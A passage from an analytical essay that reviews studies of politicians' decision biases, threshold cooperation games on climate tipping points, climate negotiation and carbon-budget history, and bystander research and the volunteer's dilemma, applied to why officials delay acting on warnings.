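Most of the people in these studies are not policymakers. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision problems to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They concluded that politicians are at least as prone to common biases as citizens are. The detailed results, in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, are more mixed.

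Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians and citizens about a $500 million loan programme that had returned less money than planned. Of 382 politicians, 84% would put in another $100 million, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that politicians are more inclined to keep investing because of money already spent. But the scenario included a forecast by officials that the extra money would recover the whole loss. Politicians' support was no higher when the loss was $200 million (81%) than when it was $50 million (86%), so they may simply have trusted the forecast.

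In another problem, politicians and citizens chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a disease outbreak. Of 154 politicians, 41% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as gains, and 80% did when they were described as losses. The figures for citizens were 36% and 71%. Campaigners who describe a trend in terms of losses may therefore encourage delay, because waiting is a gamble for an audience that hopes the trend will level off by itself.

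The result most relevant to deferral came from a choice between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The first plan was chosen by 69% of politicians when it was described as the status quo, but by only about 34% when the second plan was. Overall, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens preferred whichever plan had the status quo label. The margins of error overlap, so the claim that politicians favor existing policy more than citizens do is weak, but the label clearly had a large effect on both groups. In the salt meeting, the status quo is another briefing in six months, and the pipeline is a departure from it.

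The politicians did not seem unusually impatient. They could have $10 million for a community centre in six months, or more money if they waited two years. On average, they wanted $14.3 million to wait, and citizens wanted $14.6 million. Mentioning an election made no reliable difference to the politicians' answers. Whether voters reward prevention is a separate question. All these choices were hypothetical, and none involved a trend.

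### How officials use evidence

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people, whom they recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning programme officers and other mid-level government staff, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Participants said how likely they thought various effects of an aid programme were, saw the results of some studies, and then answered again. Vivalt and Coville calculated how far each person had moved:

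new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

The weight k is 0 for someone who ignores the study and 1 for someone who adopts its result. For a person who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, k is larger the less certain their earlier belief was and the more precise the study is.

Participants changed their beliefs more when the results were better than they had expected. The odds of k being above one half were about twice as high for good news as for bad. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, although this result was less consistent. In a simulation, someone with both biases expected an effect of 4.5 percentage points after seeing six studies, compared with 4.1 for a perfect Bayesian, and was too confident in that estimate. The biases did not differ significantly between policymakers, practitioners and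 researchers.

The news in this experiment was about how well aid programmes work, and even on that subject the evidence conflicts. If officials discount bad news about a danger too, they will react too weakly to a rising trend. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mainly mayors, and found little sign that they treated good and bad news differently. On average, these officials revised their beliefs when they learned a study's results and gave more weight to larger studies, though about a quarter did not change their beliefs at all.

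In one part of their experiment, Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one participant's choice. When the results for cash transfers had wide margins of error, participants gave 5.7 percentage points more of the money to research. Funding more research can be sensible when results are uncertain, but the finding suggests that a briefing that is candid about uncertainty will lead to more requests for research, whether or not there is time for it.

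### Mayors who acted after a briefing

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether a briefing affects policy, in an experiment with 1,818 mayors who were going to a convention in Brasília in 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described the letters and the evidence that they get more people to pay, and the mayors received a printed summary at the end. About 38% of those invited came.

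Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities were sending them. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Being invited raised it by only about four points, because most of the invited mayors did not attend.

The session may have worked by telling mayors that such letters existed, or by reminding them about tax collection in general. The second explanation looks less likely, because the researchers found no effect on another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying. They also accept that a plain recommendation without any evidence might have done as well. Whatever the mechanism, some local governments did something that they would not otherwise have done, an outcome that few of the other studies could have detected:

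| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Type of result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 799 people | Ratings of change after seeing a chart | Perception |
| Moore and colleagues | US Twitter users | Mentions of the weather, and mood | Perception |
| Sheffer and colleagues | Up to 382 politicians | Answers to imaginary policy problems | Stated choice |
| Vivalt and Coville | 400 officials, practitioners and researchers | Beliefs, and the division of a small real sum | Perception and a minor action |
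| Hjort and colleagues | 1,818 mayors | Whether municipalities sent the letters | Action |

The Brazilian result is evidence that officials do act on briefings. But the letters were cheap and easy to introduce, and the mayors had no trend to interpret and no threshold to wait for. More than 300 mayors attended, but each ran a separate municipality, so none could leave the letters to a colleague. In the salt case, four mayors, a minister and a water company would have to share one expensive pipeline.

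## Uncertain climate thresholds and joint action

When several parties have to pay for one measure, each has to guess what the others will do. Economists study this problem with threshold games, in which each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to give towards a common goal. The group avoids a loss only if its members give enough in total. Otherwise everyone suffers the loss, including those who gave generously.

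Researchers can vary what players know about the threshold while keeping everything else the same, which they could not do with a climate summit. In most of these games, groups that know exactly where the threshold lies usually reach it, while groups that know only a wide range usually do not, even though every player knows how bad the loss would be.

### Ten players and a costly chip

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg play such a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. Ten of them cost €0.10 each and stood for cheap emission cuts. The other ten cost €1.00 each and stood for expensive measures, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, although the instructions did not mention the climate. Every chip bought earned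 each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

In the simplest version, the group needed exactly 150 chips. The ten players' cheap chips add up to only 100, so each player must also buy five costly ones, which brings each player's spending to €6. If nine players have bought 15 chips each, the tenth would save €1.00 by stopping at 14 but lose €15.05, and so buys the last chip.

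Since everyone can reason this way, 15 chips each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. It leaves each player with €32.50, against €16 if nobody buys anything. Buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach 150 alone. So the players need enough trust to settle on the better outcome, but once each expects the others to buy 15 chips, nobody has a reason to buy fewer.

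In the other versions, the players knew only a range, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had bought their chips. Every value in the range was equally likely. If the range is W chips wide, each extra chip within it raises the group's chance of reaching the threshold by 1/W. So, on average, a chip brings its buyer

15/W + 0.05 euros

If the range runs from 100 to 200, its width W is 100, and an expensive chip costs €1.00 but returns only €0.20 to its buyer. The return rises to €0.80 at W = 20, which is still a loss, and to €1.55 at W = 10, which makes the chip worth buying. The break-even width is about 15.8.

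The calculation is different for the group because ten people share the benefit. Even at W = 100, a costly chip brings the group €2.00, twice its price. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200 chips, but each member would gain more by leaving the costly ones to the others. Members can have this incentive to free-ride without doubting the danger.

Barrett and Dannenberg therefore expected groups to succeed at a width of 10 and fail at a width of 20:

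| Threshold | Value of a costly chip to its buyer | Average group pledge | Average group purchase | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that made themselves safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last one needed | 147 | 151 | 98% | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 151 | 154 | 80% | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 151 | 117 | 55% | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 154 | 113 | 46% | 0% |
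| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 158 | 77 | 18% | 0% |

Cooperation collapsed between widths of 10 and 20, as the model predicted. At a width of 20, the best group bought 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold. The 40% figure at a width of 10 understates how well those groups did, since the other six still had a 30% to 80% chance of escaping the loss. With only ten groups in each version, luck could easily explain the difference between them and the groups that knew the threshold, but not the collapse between 10 and 20.

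The pledges may matter more to climate negotiators. Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and made a nonbinding pledge of how many they would buy. As the range of possible thresholds widened, pledges rose slightly and purchases fell by half. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports the players' main reasons for pledging. Among those who knew the threshold, 71% pledged to signal what they would do or to build trust. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 66% pledged to get the others to contribute, so a generous pledge can be a way of leaving the contributions to others.

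Not everyone who held back was free-riding, though. Asked about their purchases in that version, 24% mentioned their own earnings, 30% mentioned distrust or resignation, and 33% had bought cheap chips as a compromise or because they were cheap. An observer can't tell a player who hopes others will pay from one who expects them not to. Proof that the others were paying might persuade the distrustful player to contribute, but it wouldn't persuade the free-rider.

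### Which kind of ignorance matters

Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to harm cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold's location. In their earlier *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups still cooperated when they did not know the size of the loss, as long as they knew where the threshold was. This may be because stopping one chip short of a known threshold is still a bad trade. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a player who does so loses about €15 on average to save €1. When the location is unknown, each chip changes the chance of that loss only slightly, so a player has less reason to contribute it. This evidence suggests that scientific disagreement about how bad the harm will be hinders joint action less than disagreement about where it starts.

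A spinning wheel also gives players known odds, which real thresholds lack. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) withheld the odds in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. Players in groups of six had €40 each and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group missed the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

Every group that knew the threshold, €120, reached it. Groups did worse when it could lie anywhere between €0 and €240, and contributions were especially low and erratic when the players did not know the odds either. In one version, a student in another room had set the odds by placing 50 balls on a grid without knowing their purpose. Playing without known odds is closer to the position of a climate negotiator, who may hear a very wide range for the collapse of the Atlantic currents, with no agreed odds within it. Groups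 coped better with the uncertainty when members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

People can also create this kind of doubt on purpose. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) describes misinformation as a second source of threshold uncertainty, arguably more pressing than gaps in the science. If so, a company that profits from delay does not need to deny that a threshold exists. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, it would only have to persuade the players that the range was 20 chips wide instead of 10.

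Even so, the games suggest that scientists should keep talking about thresholds they cannot locate. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, some groups played without a threshold, so the only benefit of buying a chip was the €0.05 it brought every player. These groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 for groups facing a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. Theory predicts that both kinds of group would buy none.

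The prospect of an uncertain catastrophe led people to contribute more than steady, certain harm did. The extra contributions rarely improved a group's odds of avoiding the catastrophe, because a group had to contribute more than 100 chips to have any chance, and only one group did, giving it a 7% chance. But the extra chips still paid every player a little, just as extra emission cuts would still reduce ordinary warming.

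### Warnings that arrive halfway

Climate scientists hope to narrow the range by detecting early-warning signals, statistical signs that part of the climate system is becoming less stable. In the games so far, players either had precise information from the start or never got it. A real signal, however, would reach governments after years of wide uncertainty, when they may have become used to doing little.

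Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, recreated this with 240 people in groups of six, using almost the same rules as Dannenberg and colleagues. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew at first only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some of these groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156 (within 30% of the middle value), and others that it lay between $108 and $132 (within 10%).

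Only the narrower warning raised contributions. Groups that received it gave $124 in total, compared with $101 for groups that received no warning and $119 for groups that knew the threshold from the start. Groups with the narrower warning had an average 61% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% without a warning and 90% with a known threshold. With ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% is not statistically reliable, so the experiment does not establish that a narrower warning helps groups avoid the loss.

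Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten gave the $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed for $120, the middle of the range, which left them with an even chance of losing, although aiming for $132 would have cost each player only $2 more. A government that plans to be ready on the expected date of a crossing makes the same mistake. The mistake may not be simple carelessness, however, because $124 is almost exactly what Hurlstone and colleagues had calculated for players who each look after their own money.

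In these experiments the warning made the threshold clearer but left it where people expected it. In 2026, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested warnings that the threshold was closer than players had thought, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They recruited 750 people online, put them into 150 groups of five, and gave each player 40 tokens. A threshold of 100 tokens required half of a group's tokens, and one of 150 required three quarters.

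| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
| --- | --- |
| The threshold was 150 | 64% |
| It was between 100 and 200 | 28% |
| At first, between 50 and 150; from halfway, between 135 and 165 | 28% |
| At first, between 50 and 150; from halfway, between 145 and 155 | 36% |

More than a third of the groups failed even though they knew the high threshold from the start. Certainty helps, but it does not guarantee cooperation when the threshold is high.

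The warned groups gave more in the second half than groups that had known only a wide range throughout, but they did not reach 150 tokens reliably more often than groups that had faced a range from 100 to 200 all along. This was partly because they had run short of time. Each of the five players could give at most four tokens a round, so a group could add no more than 100 in the last five rounds. A group that had given 50 by halfway, a sensible pace for a threshold of 100, could reach 150 only if every member gave the maximum in every remaining round. For any group that had given less, the warning came too late to reach 150.

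At the low threshold, unlike in earlier studies, groups that knew only a range from 50 to 150 did not give reliably less than groups that knew the threshold was 100. All of the groups that knew the figure reached it, as did 80% of the groups that knew only the range, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Hurlstone and colleagues think the results differ from earlier ones most likely because their range was narrower than in previous games of this type. Whether uncertainty about a threshold makes people stop cooperating seems to depend on how wide the range is, and perhaps also on how much the players have to give.

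The new warning also affected how well pledges predicted contributions. The pledges that players made halfway predicted what their groups eventually gave, but their initial pledges did not. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that treaties should require countries to submit new pledges when scientists revise a threshold.

### When the deadline is uncertain

A group may know exactly how much it has to do but not by when. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) had 246 people play a collective risk game in groups of six, with a known threshold of 120 units. Some groups knew the game would last ten rounds. For others, a die roll decided after each round whether the game ended, starting from round eight in one version and round six in another. The average length was ten rounds in all three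 versions.

Successful groups that knew the deadline reached the threshold only in the last round. When the deadline was uncertain, players gave more at the start, and successful groups reached the threshold by about round eight. These groups also shared the burden less equally. In successful groups, 44% of players gave exactly their fair share, half their money, when the deadline was known, but only 19% did when it was most uncertain.

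Starting earlier did not make the groups more successful. Eight of 12 groups reached the threshold with a known deadline, nine of 14 with a slightly uncertain one and seven of 15 with a very uncertain one, and differences of that size could be chance. Still, the result raises an awkward possibility for briefings. An agency that gives one expected year for a crossing may encourage its audience to aim for that year, while one that gives an honest spread of dates may get an earlier start. (The players had little reason to wait except to see what others did. In the game, no survey was on its way and the measure was not going to get cheaper.)

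An interim deadline could have a similar effect. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups also had to reach an intermediate threshold by the middle of the game. This requirement modestly raised the number of groups that reached the final threshold.

### From students to states

Researchers apply these games to pandemics and new technologies such as AI as well as to the climate, but the comparison gets harder to defend the more the situation differs from the laboratory. The players risked a few tens of euros or pounds they had just been given, while a head of government spends public money, answers to voters and coalition partners, and meets the same counterparts in many other negotiations.

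Players in these games are also usually equal, unlike countries. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a catastrophe that the world can avoid only if China and the United States cut emissions. A large emitter that trusts enough others to act then has its own reason to cut, because its share could decide the outcome, but a small country has no such reason. The game with ten equal players may therefore underestimate the largest emitters' willingness to cut and overestimate that of other countries.

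In the games, the loss comes within the hour and affects everyone equally, but a real threshold can be very different. Milkoreit (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, expects warm-water coral reefs, now at their tipping point, to die back over the next two decades. Few of the ministers who might have prevented this will still be in office to answer for it.

The size of the effect also depends on the rules. When players could buy chips only once and the range was wide, their chance of avoiding the loss was close to zero, but it was about 42% when they played ten rounds and could watch one another, even with a wider range. These experiments therefore cannot establish how precisely scientists would have to locate a climate threshold before states cooperated. Hurlstone and colleagues, who treat their two thresholds as stand-ins for 2 °C and 1.5 °C, accept that matching the numbers to the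 real negotiations is extremely difficult. The games do provide a reason why governments could all believe a warning and still not act on it.

They also leave out most of what states can do to one another. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members agreed to restrict trade to enforce it. The warning about ozone led to global action, and countries did not have to locate a threshold first. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should worry less about agreeing on a collective target and more about how to enforce whatever they agree.

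### From no number to two

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not say at what level the danger begins. Negotiators first agreed on a figure, 2 °C, in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, which presented it as the scientific view. A year later in Cancún, they were already discussing whether it should be 1.5 °C. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a limit "well below" 2 °C and promised to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C.

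These talks did not become easier after countries agreed on a number in 2009. Putting a policy target in a treaty does not establish where a natural threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg use the polar ice sheets as an example. Evidence from past climates suggests that the ice sheets tip somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. On a rough reading of their model, countries would do best collectively by staying at 350, but if each acted in its own interest, the concentration would pass 550 unless the loss from tipping were very large relative to the width of that range.

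Events since then look rather like the game with the widest range. Warming had reached about 1.35 °C by 2025. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) declared that a breach of 1.5 °C was "imminent and unavoidable". Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Even on the best path that UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C before returning to 1.5 °C by 2100.

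| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts from 2025 levels needed for that path | 18% | 45% |
| Cuts if countries carry out their pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that UNEP projects 2.6 °C of warming this century if countries keep their pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies. As in the game, the pledges are too small to meet the goal, and current action falls short of them.

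The record fits the claim that threshold uncertainty hinders cooperation, but it is a weak test of that claim. Ordinary free-riding, a powerful coal industry, or voters who dislike fuel taxes would produce the same order even without a threshold.

The COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, a month after UNEP's announcement, did little to close the gap. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main political text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) and report that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its weak provisions on finance. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a global target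 of getting 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035.

Chatterjee and Kung also report that the talks on cutting emissions faster and on what national pledges should contain ended without agreement. Both topics went onto the agenda of the next summit under Rule 16 of the draft rules of procedure, which carries over any unfinished item automatically unless the parties decide otherwise. Deferral is therefore the default at these summits, and no government has to propose or defend it.

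### Carbon budgets and "still time"

In *Climate advisers must maintain integrity*, a 2015 comment in *Nature*, the German political scientist Oliver Geden offered an explanation for delay that does not depend on threshold games. He criticized the message that time is running out to meet the 2 °C target but the world can still do so by acting now. He argued that advisers could repeat this message even as emissions rose because they kept changing the assumptions in their models, above all by adding large-scale removal of carbon dioxide later in the century. Politicians wanted to hear that the target was still feasible, and as long as advisers told them so, they could put off emissions cuts without giving up the target.

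Carbon budgets were supposed to prevent this. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a total that they can still emit:

remaining budget ≈ (limit − warming so far) ÷ warming per tonne

Every year of emissions uses up part of the carbon budget, which ought to make delay visible. But to calculate the budget, scientists have to estimate the warming so far and the warming per tonne, allow for other greenhouse gases, and choose how sure they want to be of staying below the limit. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, put the budget for a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C at 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, counted from 2011. In 2018, after seven more years of emissions at around 40 billion tonnes a year, it put the budget at 420 billion,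 counted from 2018. The IPCC had good scientific reasons for the change, but a government that had done nothing in the meantime appeared to have lost nothing by waiting. If models allow for removing carbon dioxide later, governments can also exceed the budget and promise to remove the excess.

UNEP's reports offer some support for Geden. Judging by Carbon Brief's coverage, UNEP said in 2016 that the world had three years to save the 1.5 °C target, and in 2019 that the target was slipping out of reach. It did not declare until 2026 that the target could no longer be met without a substantial overshoot. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), still describes the goals of the Paris Agreement as "within reach".

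UNEP also changed how it measures the gap between pledges and the 1.5 °C goal. The path in its 2025 report assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020, which would leave a gap of 25 billion tonnes in 2035. The path in the 2026 report assumes that they begin in 2025 and allows more warming along the way, which makes the gap 16 billion tonnes. The gap therefore shrank by 9 billion tonnes without any cut in emissions. UNEP is open about the change, and a path that began in 2020 is no use for planning in 2026. But if the start date moves every few years, governments never have to face the full consequences of having waited.

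One reply to Geden is that "still possible if" is a conditional statement and can be true. An adviser who says a target is out of reach while it is still physically achievable is making a political judgement, and may help cause the failure. This is a fair defence of the models but a weaker one of the briefings, because their audience may remember "still possible" and forget the conditions. It also does not address whether the conditions were ever realistic.

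A stronger reply is that emissions growth slowed after governments set their targets, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. UNEP finds that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than predicted ten years ago, and that climate policies have reduced emissions. It is hard to determine how much of this is due to the targets, since cheap solar panels would have sold well without them. But these changes count against the idea that talk of "still time" has produced only delay.

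There is still time to limit warming, and 1.8 °C is better than 2.6 °C whether or not a threshold lies in between. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. A minister who hears this figure learns how much warming five years of waiting will add, and cannot answer that the deadline is still some way off. Nobody seems to have tested whether ministers would do more after hearing it than after hearing "still time". Players who faced only gradual harm bought the fewest chips, which is a reason to mention the thresholds as well.

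In *An actionable climate target* (2016), Geden proposed a target of zero emissions instead. No country can meet or miss 1.5 °C by itself, and a global carbon budget does not specify how much Poland, for example, may emit. A zero target applies to every country, city and company, and anyone can check whether their emissions are falling towards it. But it sets no date, and a government that promises zero by 2050 can leave most of the cuts to its successors unless a law or a court has fixed how much it must cut in the meantime.

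## Diffusion of responsibility among people

A threshold game takes many contributors, but many situations need only one person to act. Any of the four mayors, for example, could ring the ministry the next morning and ask who is planning the pipeline. Social psychologists have studied such situations since the 1960s, mostly by staging emergencies in front of strangers. They found that people are often slower to help when others could help too, and not always because they want to leave the burden to someone else.

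The research began with a 1964 *New York Times* report, since disputed, that 38 people had watched for half an hour as a man attacked Kitty Genovese in New York, and that nobody had called the police until she was dead. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) found no evidence for this in the court records. Only three eyewitnesses testified, one of them had shouted and scared the attacker off, and residents later said that they had called the police. The experiments inspired by the report do not depend on its accuracy.

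### From noticing to acting

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané divided helping into five steps. A person has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility for doing something, work out what to do, and then do it. Someone who fails to complete any one of these steps doesn't help, so an observer can't easily tell which step was missed.

Pluralistic ignorance works at the second step, when other people's calm misleads someone about whether anything is wrong. Diffusion of responsibility works at the third, among people who may be sure that something is wrong. Fear of being judged works mostly at the last step, when someone knows what to do but dreads looking foolish over a false alarm. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* calls this audience inhibition. It can also add to pluralistic ignorance at the second step, since people who hide their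 worry to avoid embarrassment look calm to everyone else.

A free-rider has no trouble with interpretation or embarrassment. Suppose four neighbours smell gas in their stairwell. Whoever calls the gas company will have to stay in for an hour to meet the technician, and all four go back to their flats without calling:

- Ana saw that the others looked relaxed and decided that it was somebody's cooking.
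- Ben thinks it probably is gas, but doesn't want to be the man who emptied the building over a burnt pan.
- Chloe is sure it is gas, but with four people in the stairwell she doesn't feel that calling is her job in particular.
- Dev is sure too, and would call if he were alone. He is waiting by the door in the hope that someone else will give up the hour.

If a gas alarm goes off, Ana will probably call, and so may Ben, because he no longer risks looking silly. An anonymous reporting line would help Ben but not Ana. Learning that nobody has called yet should prompt Dev to call, since he was counting on someone else to do it. It may not prompt Chloe, because calling is still no more her job than anyone else's. In practice, one person can have several of these motives at once and may not know it.

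### The seizure and the smoke

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, designed an experiment around the third step. They recruited 72 New York University students, mostly women, to discuss college life over an intercom from separate rooms. The students heard a recording of a supposed fellow student, who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help.

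Each participant believed either that she was alone on the line with him or that one or four others were also listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, so she could not find out what the others were doing. Darley and Latané measured how long she took to leave her room. An assistant was at the end of the corridor.

| Others believed to be listening | Participants | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time | Calculated chance that at least one listener would report it |
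| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 85% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column answers the question that matters to the victim. If each of n people helps with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Five listeners at 31% each are therefore about as likely to provide help as one listener at 85%, but the help comes later. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, a single listener would have helped in about half of cases, while five would not have helped at all. After the first minute, the chance that somebody had helped was high whatever the number of listeners. When a pipeline takes twelve years to build, help that comes late may be useless.

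The participants who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether he was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that they were still torn about helping and had never decided against it. Participants who thought others were listening denied that this had affected them. If officials understand their own hesitation as poorly, asking them afterwards why they put off a decision will not reveal much.

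Participants could not observe how the others were reacting, so the experiment rules out the explanation that they took their cue from the others' calm. But it does not separate a weaker feeling of responsibility from other explanations. Darley and Latané mention two, that people expect a smaller share of the blame and that they assume someone has already gone for help. Some participants may also have been free-riding. The samples were also small, and the 31% represents four of thirteen women.

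A second experiment from 1968, by Latané and Darley, looked at how people notice and interpret a possible emergency. As CNM's online psychology textbook describes it, people filled in a questionnaire in a small room while the researchers let in white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Of 24 men alone in the room, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. Only one in ten did so when sitting with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went on writing. When all three people were real participants, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups.

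By the same formula, if each of three men had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one should have reported it in 98% of groups. In fact, someone reported it in 38%. Men in groups were also slower to notice the smoke, perhaps because it is rude to stare around a room full of strangers. Those who did not report it had found harmless explanations, such as steam or the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them fill in the questionnaire honestly.

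So the presence of others greatly reduced the chance that a group would respond to the smoke, while in the separate rooms it mainly caused delay. The obvious difference is that the men could see one another staying calm, though smoke is also easier to explain away than a man choking. The effect of seeing others stay calm is worrying for anyone who gives briefings, because seven officials around a table are much more like the men in the smoky room than the women on the intercom.

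### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed that the same pattern can arise among people who are neither confused nor embarrassed. In his game, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member helps, but anyone who helps takes a loss. Let b be the benefit to each person and c the loss to each helper, with c smaller than b. All N members decide at the same moment, without talking.

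Somebody who helps is certain to end up with b − c. Somebody who does not help gets b, unless all the others hold back too. If each person holds back with probability q, the chance that all N − 1 others do so is q^(N−1). People will be undecided between helping and holding back only if both are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, so each person holds back with probability

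q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

and the chance that nobody helps is q multiplied by itself N times:

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If helping costs a quarter of what it brings each person, the results are as follows:

| People who could help | Chance that a given person helps | Chance that nobody helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 4 | 37% | 16% |
| 7 | 21% | 20% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 25% |

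In the model, adding people makes it more likely that nobody helps, because each person's growing reluctance more than cancels out the larger number of possible helpers. However large the group becomes, though, the chance that nobody helps never exceeds c/b. If the effort of making a phone call is only a hundredth of the benefit to a mayor, the chance that nobody calls is at most 1%. Making it easier to act first could therefore do more good than reducing the size of the group.

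The formula describes the equilibrium in which everyone behaves the same way. Diekmann (1993) points out that the game also has N other equilibria, in each of which one particular person helps and the rest rely on that person. These equilibria avoid both failure and wasted effort, but people usually need some coordination to reach one, so it is worth testing requests addressed to a single named person.

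Free-riding and a weaker sense of responsibility in larger groups would produce mostly the same behavior. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, separated the two explanations by looking at when people help. In a laboratory game, a "victim" lost money every second until somebody paid a fixed cost to stop it. A person who feels less responsible has a reason not to pay but no reason to delay paying, while a free-rider has a reason to wait because someone else might pay first.

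Most people who were the only possible helper paid at once. With two possible helpers, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Everyone knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so neither pluralistic ignorance nor fear of a false alarm can explain the wait. This is good evidence that free-riding can produce a bystander effect by itself, but it does not show that the 1968 participants were free-riding, since they had much less time to think and no money at stake.

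### Why somebody usually helps anyway

Campos-Mercade's experiment also contradicted the standard model, because victims got help sooner and more often when more people could give it. About 30% of participants never helped, so a victim with only one possible helper has about a 30% chance of depending on someone who never helps. The chance that every possible helper is of this type falls to 9% with two people and to under 1% with four. The model doesn't predict this effect because it assumes that everyone is equally willing to help.

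Other laboratory studies had similar results. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were still more likely to get at least one volunteer. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports the same pattern in a game about giving money away. Each person gave less often when others could also give, but the recipient ended up with more.

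Whether a group is more likely than one person to do the right thing seems to depend on what people would do alone. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, compared a laboratory experiment with earlier field experiments. If most people are willing to make the sacrifice that doing right requires, a person alone is more likely to act than a group is, because the presence of others can only make that person hesitate. If most are unwilling, a group is more likely to act because it is more likely to include someone who is willing. An agency that expects any competent official to act on its warning should therefore send it to one official, while an agency that expects most officials to ignore it has a reason to send it to many.

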